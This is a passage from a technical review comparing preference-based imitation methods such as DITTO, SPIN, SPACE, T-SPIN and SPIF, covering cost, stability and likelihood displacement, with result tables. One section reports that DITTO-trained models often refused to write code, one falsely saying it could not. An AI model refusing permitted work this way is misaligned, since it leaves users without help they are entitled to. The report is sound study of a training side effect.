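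Below 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, buying more preference pairs helped. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. But training without demonstrations worked badly in mathematics, where the model often gave an answer without any working. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved results by 15–20%.

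These comparisons treat a demonstration and a preference pair as costing the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematical data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost \$0.0023 and a preference label \$0.0011. The ratio could be very different for human work, particularly if only an expert can write the demonstrations.

The advantage of demonstrations alone in small datasets is compatible with DITTO's advantage over cloning, because the comparisons come from different sources. In *Balancing the Budget*, every preference pair used money that could have bought a demonstration. DITTO makes its comparisons from the demonstrations it already has, so they add computation but no human work.

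### Training time and lost skills

DITTO took 15 minutes on seven demonstrations, and cloning took 2. Most of the extra time went on generating answers, which faster sampling software could shorten. The extra 13 minutes on a single graphics processor hardly matter for one writer, but they add up to more than 200,000 processor-hours for a service that trains a separate model for each of a million users.

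Training on one person's emails also damaged other abilities. Models trained with DITTO often refused to write programs, and one replied that it had no idea how to write code. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model for one randomly chosen author solved 13% of the problems, down from 31% before training. The test did not include a model trained by behavioural cloning, so the loss may not be specific to DITTO.

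Shaikh and colleagues had trained DITTO with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. As a simple remedy, they used the original model to determine, for each request, whether to switch those weights on. This returned the HumanEval score to 31%, but it adds a check to every request.

### A retest against prompting

Prompting is a fourth way to use a few demonstrations, and it needs no training. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared DITTO with prompted models on the same two collections of texts, again with seven training texts for each of twenty authors. Cho had also worked on DITTO, so the comparison was not fully independent.

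TICL uses DITTO's idea but changes the prompt instead of the model. The model drafts a text for one of the author's writing tasks, compares it with the author's own text and explains how the styles differ. The draft and the explanation then go into the prompt as an example of what to avoid. Four passes over seven texts produce at most 28 drafts, about a tenth of the number used in DITTO's original experiments.

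GPT-4o acted as judge. The first two columns of figures show how often it preferred each method's text to DITTO's, and the last two show how often it preferred that text to the author's own writing.

| Method | Over DITTO, emails and essays | Over DITTO, news | Over the author, emails and essays | Over the author, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO on Mistral 7B | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
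| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples only | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

DITTO beat a prompted GPT-4 in the original study, but here a prompted Claude 3 Sonnet easily beat DITTO. Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the news articles were in Claude's training data, so they rely mainly on the emails and essays. The comparison also involves models of very different ability. TICL worked poorly on Mistral 7B, and nobody ran DITTO on Claude or GPT-4o here. For a developer, the result suggests that using a stronger model can help more than training a weaker one, but it doesn't show whether training or prompting makes better use of the same seven texts in the same model.

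Another of their tests measured how much rejected answers help. On emails and essays, adding failed drafts without explanations raised the win rate over the author by 2.5 points for both GPT-4o and Claude. Adding explanations raised it by a further 7.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Claude. DITTO's pairs contain no explanations, so the model has to learn from many examples what made each draft wrong.

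Prompting saves training time but makes every later request longer, because each one must include the examples. More examples don't always help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested prompts with up to twenty excerpts, and the model imitated authors best with five.

### Few demonstrations in control tasks

Preference losses have also moved from language models back to robotics. *POIL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy by comparing its actions with the expert's under a preference loss. It uses no discriminator or reference model, and it learns from recorded data without interacting with the environment.

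Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking figures and a simulated robot hand. It matched or outperformed cloning, IQ-Learn and two other methods that learn from demonstrations, and did particularly well with little data, including a single demonstration. IQ-Learn had already matched an expert from one demonstration on a simpler pendulum task, so this ability is not unique to preference losses.

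POIL samples actions from its policy but never carries them out, so, like cloning, it doesn't train on the states its mistakes would lead to. Any advantage over cloning must therefore come from making better use of the expert's states.

A person watching the robot can help with the missing states. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), an expert takes over when the policy is about to go wrong. The method predicts the states that would have followed and applies the expert's correction to those states too, as a series of preferences. One intervention provides many training examples, so the expert has to give fewer demonstrations. But the expert has to be present throughout training and always know the right correction, and the experiments took place only in simulation.

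### The four costs side by side

The table lists the measured data and computation requirements of the three approaches. The figures come from different tasks, so only the two training times are directly comparable.

| Approach | Demonstrations | Human comparisons | Policy samples | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Worked with seven texts per author, but unevenly; needed 25 recordings on the hopper task | None | None | 2 minutes for seven texts |
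| Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation | 4 recordings on the hopper task; no evidence for a handful of texts | None needed; rankings can reduce exploration | 25 million steps for GAIL on the hopper task; none for offline IQ-Learn | No comparable evidence |
| Demonstration-preference methods | Seven texts per author for DITTO; one recorded run for POIL | None; four emails beat 500 comparisons for one author | About 280 answers for DITTO; 50,000 per iteration for SPIN | 15 minutes for seven texts with DITTO |

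## Why training becomes unstable and how it is steadied

Behavioural cloning trains on a fixed dataset with one loss and no opponent. Its average training step shrinks as the model approaches the expert, and its average loss can't fall below the expert's entropy. For the three replies about Thursday's meeting, which the expert writes with probabilities $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, that minimum is 0.898. Cloning can still overfit, but a developer can detect this by measuring the same loss on demonstrations the model has not seen.

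Adversarial methods have no equivalent measure. The discriminator's loss can rise because the policy has improved or because the discriminator has got worse, and the policy's average reward comes from a reward function that keeps changing.

### How a game against a discriminator goes wrong

Early in training, the model's emails may differ so plainly from the author's that a good discriminator easily rejects all of them. Suppose it gives one email a probability $D$ of 0.001 of being the author's and a better email 0.002. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is about 0.001 for the first and 0.002 for the second, so the policy gains almost nothing by writing the better one. The log-odds give a stronger signal, differing by 0.69 between the two emails, but a discriminator that has only learned to reject both may rank them in the wrong order.

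Each player also changes the other's task. Suppose the reward must lie between −1 and 1, and the players take turns making their best replies, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. If the policy always writes A, it writes A more often than the expert does, so the reward player gives A a reward of −1 and every other answer a reward of 1. The policy may then switch to always writing B, and the reward player penalises B instead. The players' best replies can cycle like this forever.

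Every policy in this cycle writes only one of the three answers, which is an extreme case of *mode collapse*. A fixed reward encourages mode collapse, because the policy that maximises it writes only the highest-scoring answer.

Adversarial training is harder for text than for images because an image generator can use the discriminator's gradient to adjust each pixel slightly, but a token can't change slightly. Text generators therefore often learned by reinforcement learning from a score for the finished text, which is a noisier signal. TextGAIL applied GAIL's game to text generation. As Zeng and colleagues present it, the policy also minimises the average of $\lambda\log\pi(y'\mid x)$ over its own answers, which is $-\lambda$ times its entropy. A policy that always writes A gains nothing from this term, while one that matches the expert gains $0.898\lambda$. The term discourages collapse,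 but it rewards variety whether or not the expert's answers vary. RARO later addressed the same kind of instability with a replay buffer and ties.

SPIN has no separate discriminator, but it still trains against an opponent whose answers change between iterations. It also has the weaknesses of a preference loss.

### A gap that can always grow

SPIN's logistic loss falls as the gap between the implicit rewards of the expert's answer and the model's answer widens. The loss is 0.693 for a gap of 0, 0.049 for a gap of 3 and 0.002 for a gap of 6, but it never reaches zero. If an author's email is always preferred to the same rejected draft, no finite gap minimises the loss. The gap can keep growing because the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability can fall without limit. Cloning only raises the probability of the expert's answer, which can't exceed one.

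A small $\beta$ requires larger changes in the answers' probabilities. With SPIN's usual value of 0.1, a gap of 3 means that the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. In long answers, the change per token is modest. If both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough for the probability of each expert token to rise by 16% and that of each model token to fall by 14%.

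This weakness belongs to the preference loss, and it would be present even if the rejected answers never changed.

### When the expert's answer loses probability

The preference loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers. In the three-answer example from Zeng and colleagues, the reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never writes $y_3$. The only comparison prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reference probabilities cancel, so DPO's loss is

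$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Any policy that gives $y_1$ a positive probability and $y_2$ a probability of zero brings this to zero. Both $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.01,0,0.99)$ do so. But the second policy lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 50% to 1% and puts the other 99% on an answer that nobody compared with any other.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied how this happens in real models. It uses the term *likelihood displacement* for training in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the preference loss. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

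Training on a pair may not raise the preferred answer's probability, as it would if every answer had its own adjustable score, because answers in a language model share parameters. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

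For example, suppose the token vectors are $(2,0)$ for "No", $(3,1)$ for "Never" and $(-2,0)$ for "Yes". If the model should prefer "No" to "Never", the direction of movement is $(2,0)-(3,1)=(-1,-1)$. The table shows a step of half that size, with the token vectors fixed.

| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes (not in the pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
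| Change in score | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability after | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 2 to more than 5, as the loss requires. But because the two answers are similar, making "Never" less likely has also made "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where models gave one-word answers about whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers briefly trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

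| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the answer still means yes. In the first three rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. These runs used one prompt and one fixed pair, so displacement can happen without an opponent, a long answer or conflicting examples. It comes from the preference loss and the way the model represents answers.

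For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $s_+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors before each token of the preferred answer, and $s_-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is $\langle s_+,s_-\rangle-\lVert s_+\rVert^2$, and a higher score predicts more displacement. Measures based on shared words were worse at identifying the harmful pairs.

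Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety test from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop.

These results suggest a particular risk for SPIN, although the experiments did not use self-play. As training succeeds, SPIN's rejected answers should become more like the expert's, and similar pairs cause more displacement. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked the implicit rewards during SPIN's first iteration. The rewards for both expert and model answers fell, but the model's fell faster, so the gap between them grew. The GSIL experiments had shown the same decline.

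A simple remedy is to add a cloning term to the preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

In the three-answer example, this leaves $(1,0,0)$ as the only minimum, because any probability on $y_3$ now raises the loss. Razin and colleagues show in theory that such a term also counteracts displacement, but in the refusal experiment it worked less well than removing similar pairs. That result doesn't settle how well the term would work for SPIN, where the preferred answers are the demonstrations themselves and a developer may have too few to discard any.

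### What goes wrong between iterations

If the model writes exactly the same email as the author, the implicit rewards are equal and the loss is 0.693 for any policy. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and Wang and colleagues conclude that SPIN's objective becomes constant as the model approaches the expert, so any policy is optimal and training is unstable.

This is true only if each model answer is identical to the expert answer in its pair. A model can match the expert's distribution and still write B when the expert writes A. Suppose the model has reached the expert's distribution, $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, and $\beta=1$. Moving to $(0.8,0.15,0.05)$ would raise the average loss from 0.693 to 0.749, so the loss still favours the expert's distribution.

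The more likely problem is noise, which the opponent causes by becoming as good as the expert. Pairs in which A beats B and pairs in which B beats A both still have their full initial weight of one half. Their opposing updates cancel only if there are many expert answers to similar prompts.

Updating the reference model causes another problem. With a fixed reference, a pair whose gap has reached 3 has a weight of only 0.047. When the trained model becomes the new reference, every implicit reward returns to zero and the weight returns to 0.5. The next iteration can therefore strongly reinforce an accidental preference from the previous one again. Training does not correct errors on requests outside the demonstration set.

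Keeping the reference model fixed helped DITTO greatly with seven texts per author, but it slightly lowered SAPO's score with thousands of dialogues.

### Keeping earlier models in the game

SPIN's official code already includes one stabiliser, since the rejected answers come from the last two models rather than only the latest. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tested this and added a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. Their method, α-SPIN, replaces SPIN's KL penalty with

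$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_t)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

Expanding the logarithms shows that, up to a constant, this equals a single KL penalty whose reference model is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$. The loss is still DPO's, with this mixture as the reference.

The extra penalty keeps the model from fully matching the expert. With exact updates, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.95$, about 5% of the original log-ratio to the expert remains when the model stops changing. The penalty also doesn't fix the overshoot caused by a small $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, each exact iteration multiplies the remaining log-ratio by −9 in SPIN and by about −9.05 in α-SPIN.

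Alami and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on UltraChat, with $\alpha=0.95$. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, the model stayed too close to its starting point to improve much. The table compares two sources of rejected answers by their average score on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests.

| Source of rejected answers | 1 iteration | 2 iterations | 3 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
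| Last two models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

Using two models improved results by about 0.9 points after three iterations, and more than half of the gain came from mathematics. The evidence for the added KL penalty is weaker. It consists of MT-Bench charts in which α-SPIN did better than SPIN in some subjects, mainly the humanities and science, with no comparison with cloning. Drawing rejected answers from all earlier models, called *fictitious play*, also looked promising from the third iteration.

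### T-SPIN: a third answer

T-SPIN, from *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, addresses the loss of information as the opponent improves. It adds an answer $y_0$ from the original model and trains the current opponent's answer $y'$ to beat it. The method also removes the reference model. With $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ and $\eta$ for the weight of the new comparison, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\eta\,\ell\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

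The second comparison is still useful when $y$ and $y'$ are alike, provided the current model is better than the original. DITTO's rankings of later models over earlier ones rely on the same assumption.

The paper removes the reference because SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, while generation depends on the probability itself. In nearly half of the training pairs in SPIN's second iteration, the expert's answer had a higher reward but a lower probability than the model's. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model normally assigns a high probability to its own samples.

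Removing the reference also removes SPIN's stopping point. Once the model matches the expert, neither answer in a pair is preferred more often, so equal scores minimise the loss. Equal scores leave the model unchanged in SPIN, but in the first part of T-SPIN's loss they make every possible answer equally likely. With $\beta=1$ and that part alone, the first iteration of exact training moves the toy model from $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ to $(0.71,0.24,0.05)$, and the second moves it back. With the third answer included at the published weight of 0.1, the second iteration gives about $(0.29,0.38,0.33)$, which is still far from the expert.

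Real training stops well before the exact minimum, and no such cycle appeared in the experiments. The experiments used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model as the original SPIN study. The table gives average scores across ten tests; the starting average was 38.56.

| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
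| T-SPIN without the third answer | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN fell by only half a point after its peak, so its instability here was mild. T-SPIN kept improving and finished almost three points ahead. The middle row suggests that both changes helped, and that adding the third answer helped more than removing the reference model. Cloning scored 40.65 on the same 50,000 demonstrations and 42.01 on 200,000, so T-SPIN did better with a quarter of the data. Nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's improvement over the starting model came from two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following).

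### SPACE: a separate score for each answer

SPACE addresses likelihood displacement as GSIL does, by scoring the two answers separately. With $r$ for the implicit reward of the expert's answer, $r'$ for that of the model's, and one model answer per demonstration, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r')\big].$$

Wang and colleagues derive this from noise contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from noise. The result equals GSIL's logistic loss with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$.

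Suppose the reward has fallen to $r=-1$ for the expert's answer and $r'=-3$ for the model's. SPIN, with $\beta=1$, gives both answers a weight of 0.12. SPACE gives the expert's answer a weight of 0.73 and the model's 0.05, so training mostly raises the reward of the expert's answer. When the two answers are identical, SPACE's loss also has a stable minimum at $r=0$, where it is 1.39, compared with 1.63 at $r=1$. SPIN's loss on such a pair is the same for any $r$. But SPACE still has no lower limit on the reward of a rejected answer.

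Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, without prior fine-tuning, on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. They compared SPACE with SPIN and with self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, two other preference losses that depend on gaps. The model's average score on ten tests was 48.42 before training.

| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
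| Self-play IPO | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| Self-play SimPO | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SimPO's recovery in the last column depends on a rise of more than nine points on a single test, while most other scores barely moved, so that test's score may be a typing error. SPACE improved at every iteration, and the implicit reward of the expert's answers rose during training instead of falling. After two iterations on 50,000 demonstrations, SPACE also beat behavioural cloning on 200,000.

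Using more model answers per demonstration brought little lasting benefit. Three answers raised the average score after the first iteration from 50.18 to 51.25, but after three iterations the three-answer and standard versions both scored 51.83. The three-answer version took about 11 hours per iteration on eight graphics processors, compared with 4 hours for the standard version.

### SPIF: a target for the reward

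The unbounded gap needs a different remedy. SPIF, or self-play imitation fine-tuning, by Li and colleagues, gives each implicit reward a finite target. Let $\rho=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)$. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\big(\beta\rho-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\big(\beta\rho+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\tfrac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho^2\big].$$

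The first two terms come from LS-IQ's squared penalty on expert and model answers. They pull the rewards of expert answers towards $1/c$ and those of model answers towards $-1/c$. An answer that the expert and the model write equally often has an average target of zero, so these terms stop pushing the model to change once it matches the expert. Going past a target raises the loss, whereas SPIN's loss would keep falling. The last term, which averages over both sets of answers, discourages large changes within an iteration.

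A bounded reward doesn't by itself keep the policy close to its previous version. Li and colleagues used $c=2$ and $\beta=0.001$, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 500. The last term of the loss, with $\zeta=0.001$, is far more restrictive. If each answer's log-ratio could vary freely, minimizing the full loss would bring it to about 1 for an answer that only the expert writes, making that answer about 2.7 times as likely as before. Yet removing the last term lowered scores by less than half a point on three of four tests and by 1.9 points on the fourth. The short training runs probably also limited how far the policy moved.

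The choice of $\beta$ also affects the evidence on stability. SPIN's gradients began at about 10,000 and soon collapsed to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed between about 10 and 100. At the first step, the two losses have gradients in the same direction, but SPIN's is 100 times larger if it uses its original $\beta$ of 0.1. Scale therefore explains much of the initial difference. It does not explain the later collapse, which is consistent with a logistic loss whose gaps have become so large that almost no gradient remains.

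Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and repeated each run with five random seeds. The first three rows show average scores across four tests of knowledge and common sense after three iterations of each self-play method.

| Model and test | Start | Cloning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four tests | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
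| Mistral-7B, four tests | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, four tests | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.67 | 86.31 | 87.24 | 88.55 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.36 | 36.94 | 39.13 | 39.52 | 40.44 |

SPIF had the highest score in every row, though its lead over cloning on the four tests was only 0.7 to 1.8 points. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains levelled off after the third of six iterations. A reward target of 0.5 worked better than larger or smaller targets.

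SPACE led SPIN by 0.3 to 0.9 points on these four tests. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, it led after three iterations by 2.5 points over all ten tests but by only 1.1 on the same four, so the choice of tests explains much of the difference between the studies.

SPIN's average score on the four tests rose at every iteration for the two smaller models and fell by less than 0.1 points in the last iteration for the largest. SPIN's gradients were erratic in the run that Li and colleagues plotted, but its scores did not collapse as they did in Zeng and colleagues' second iteration.
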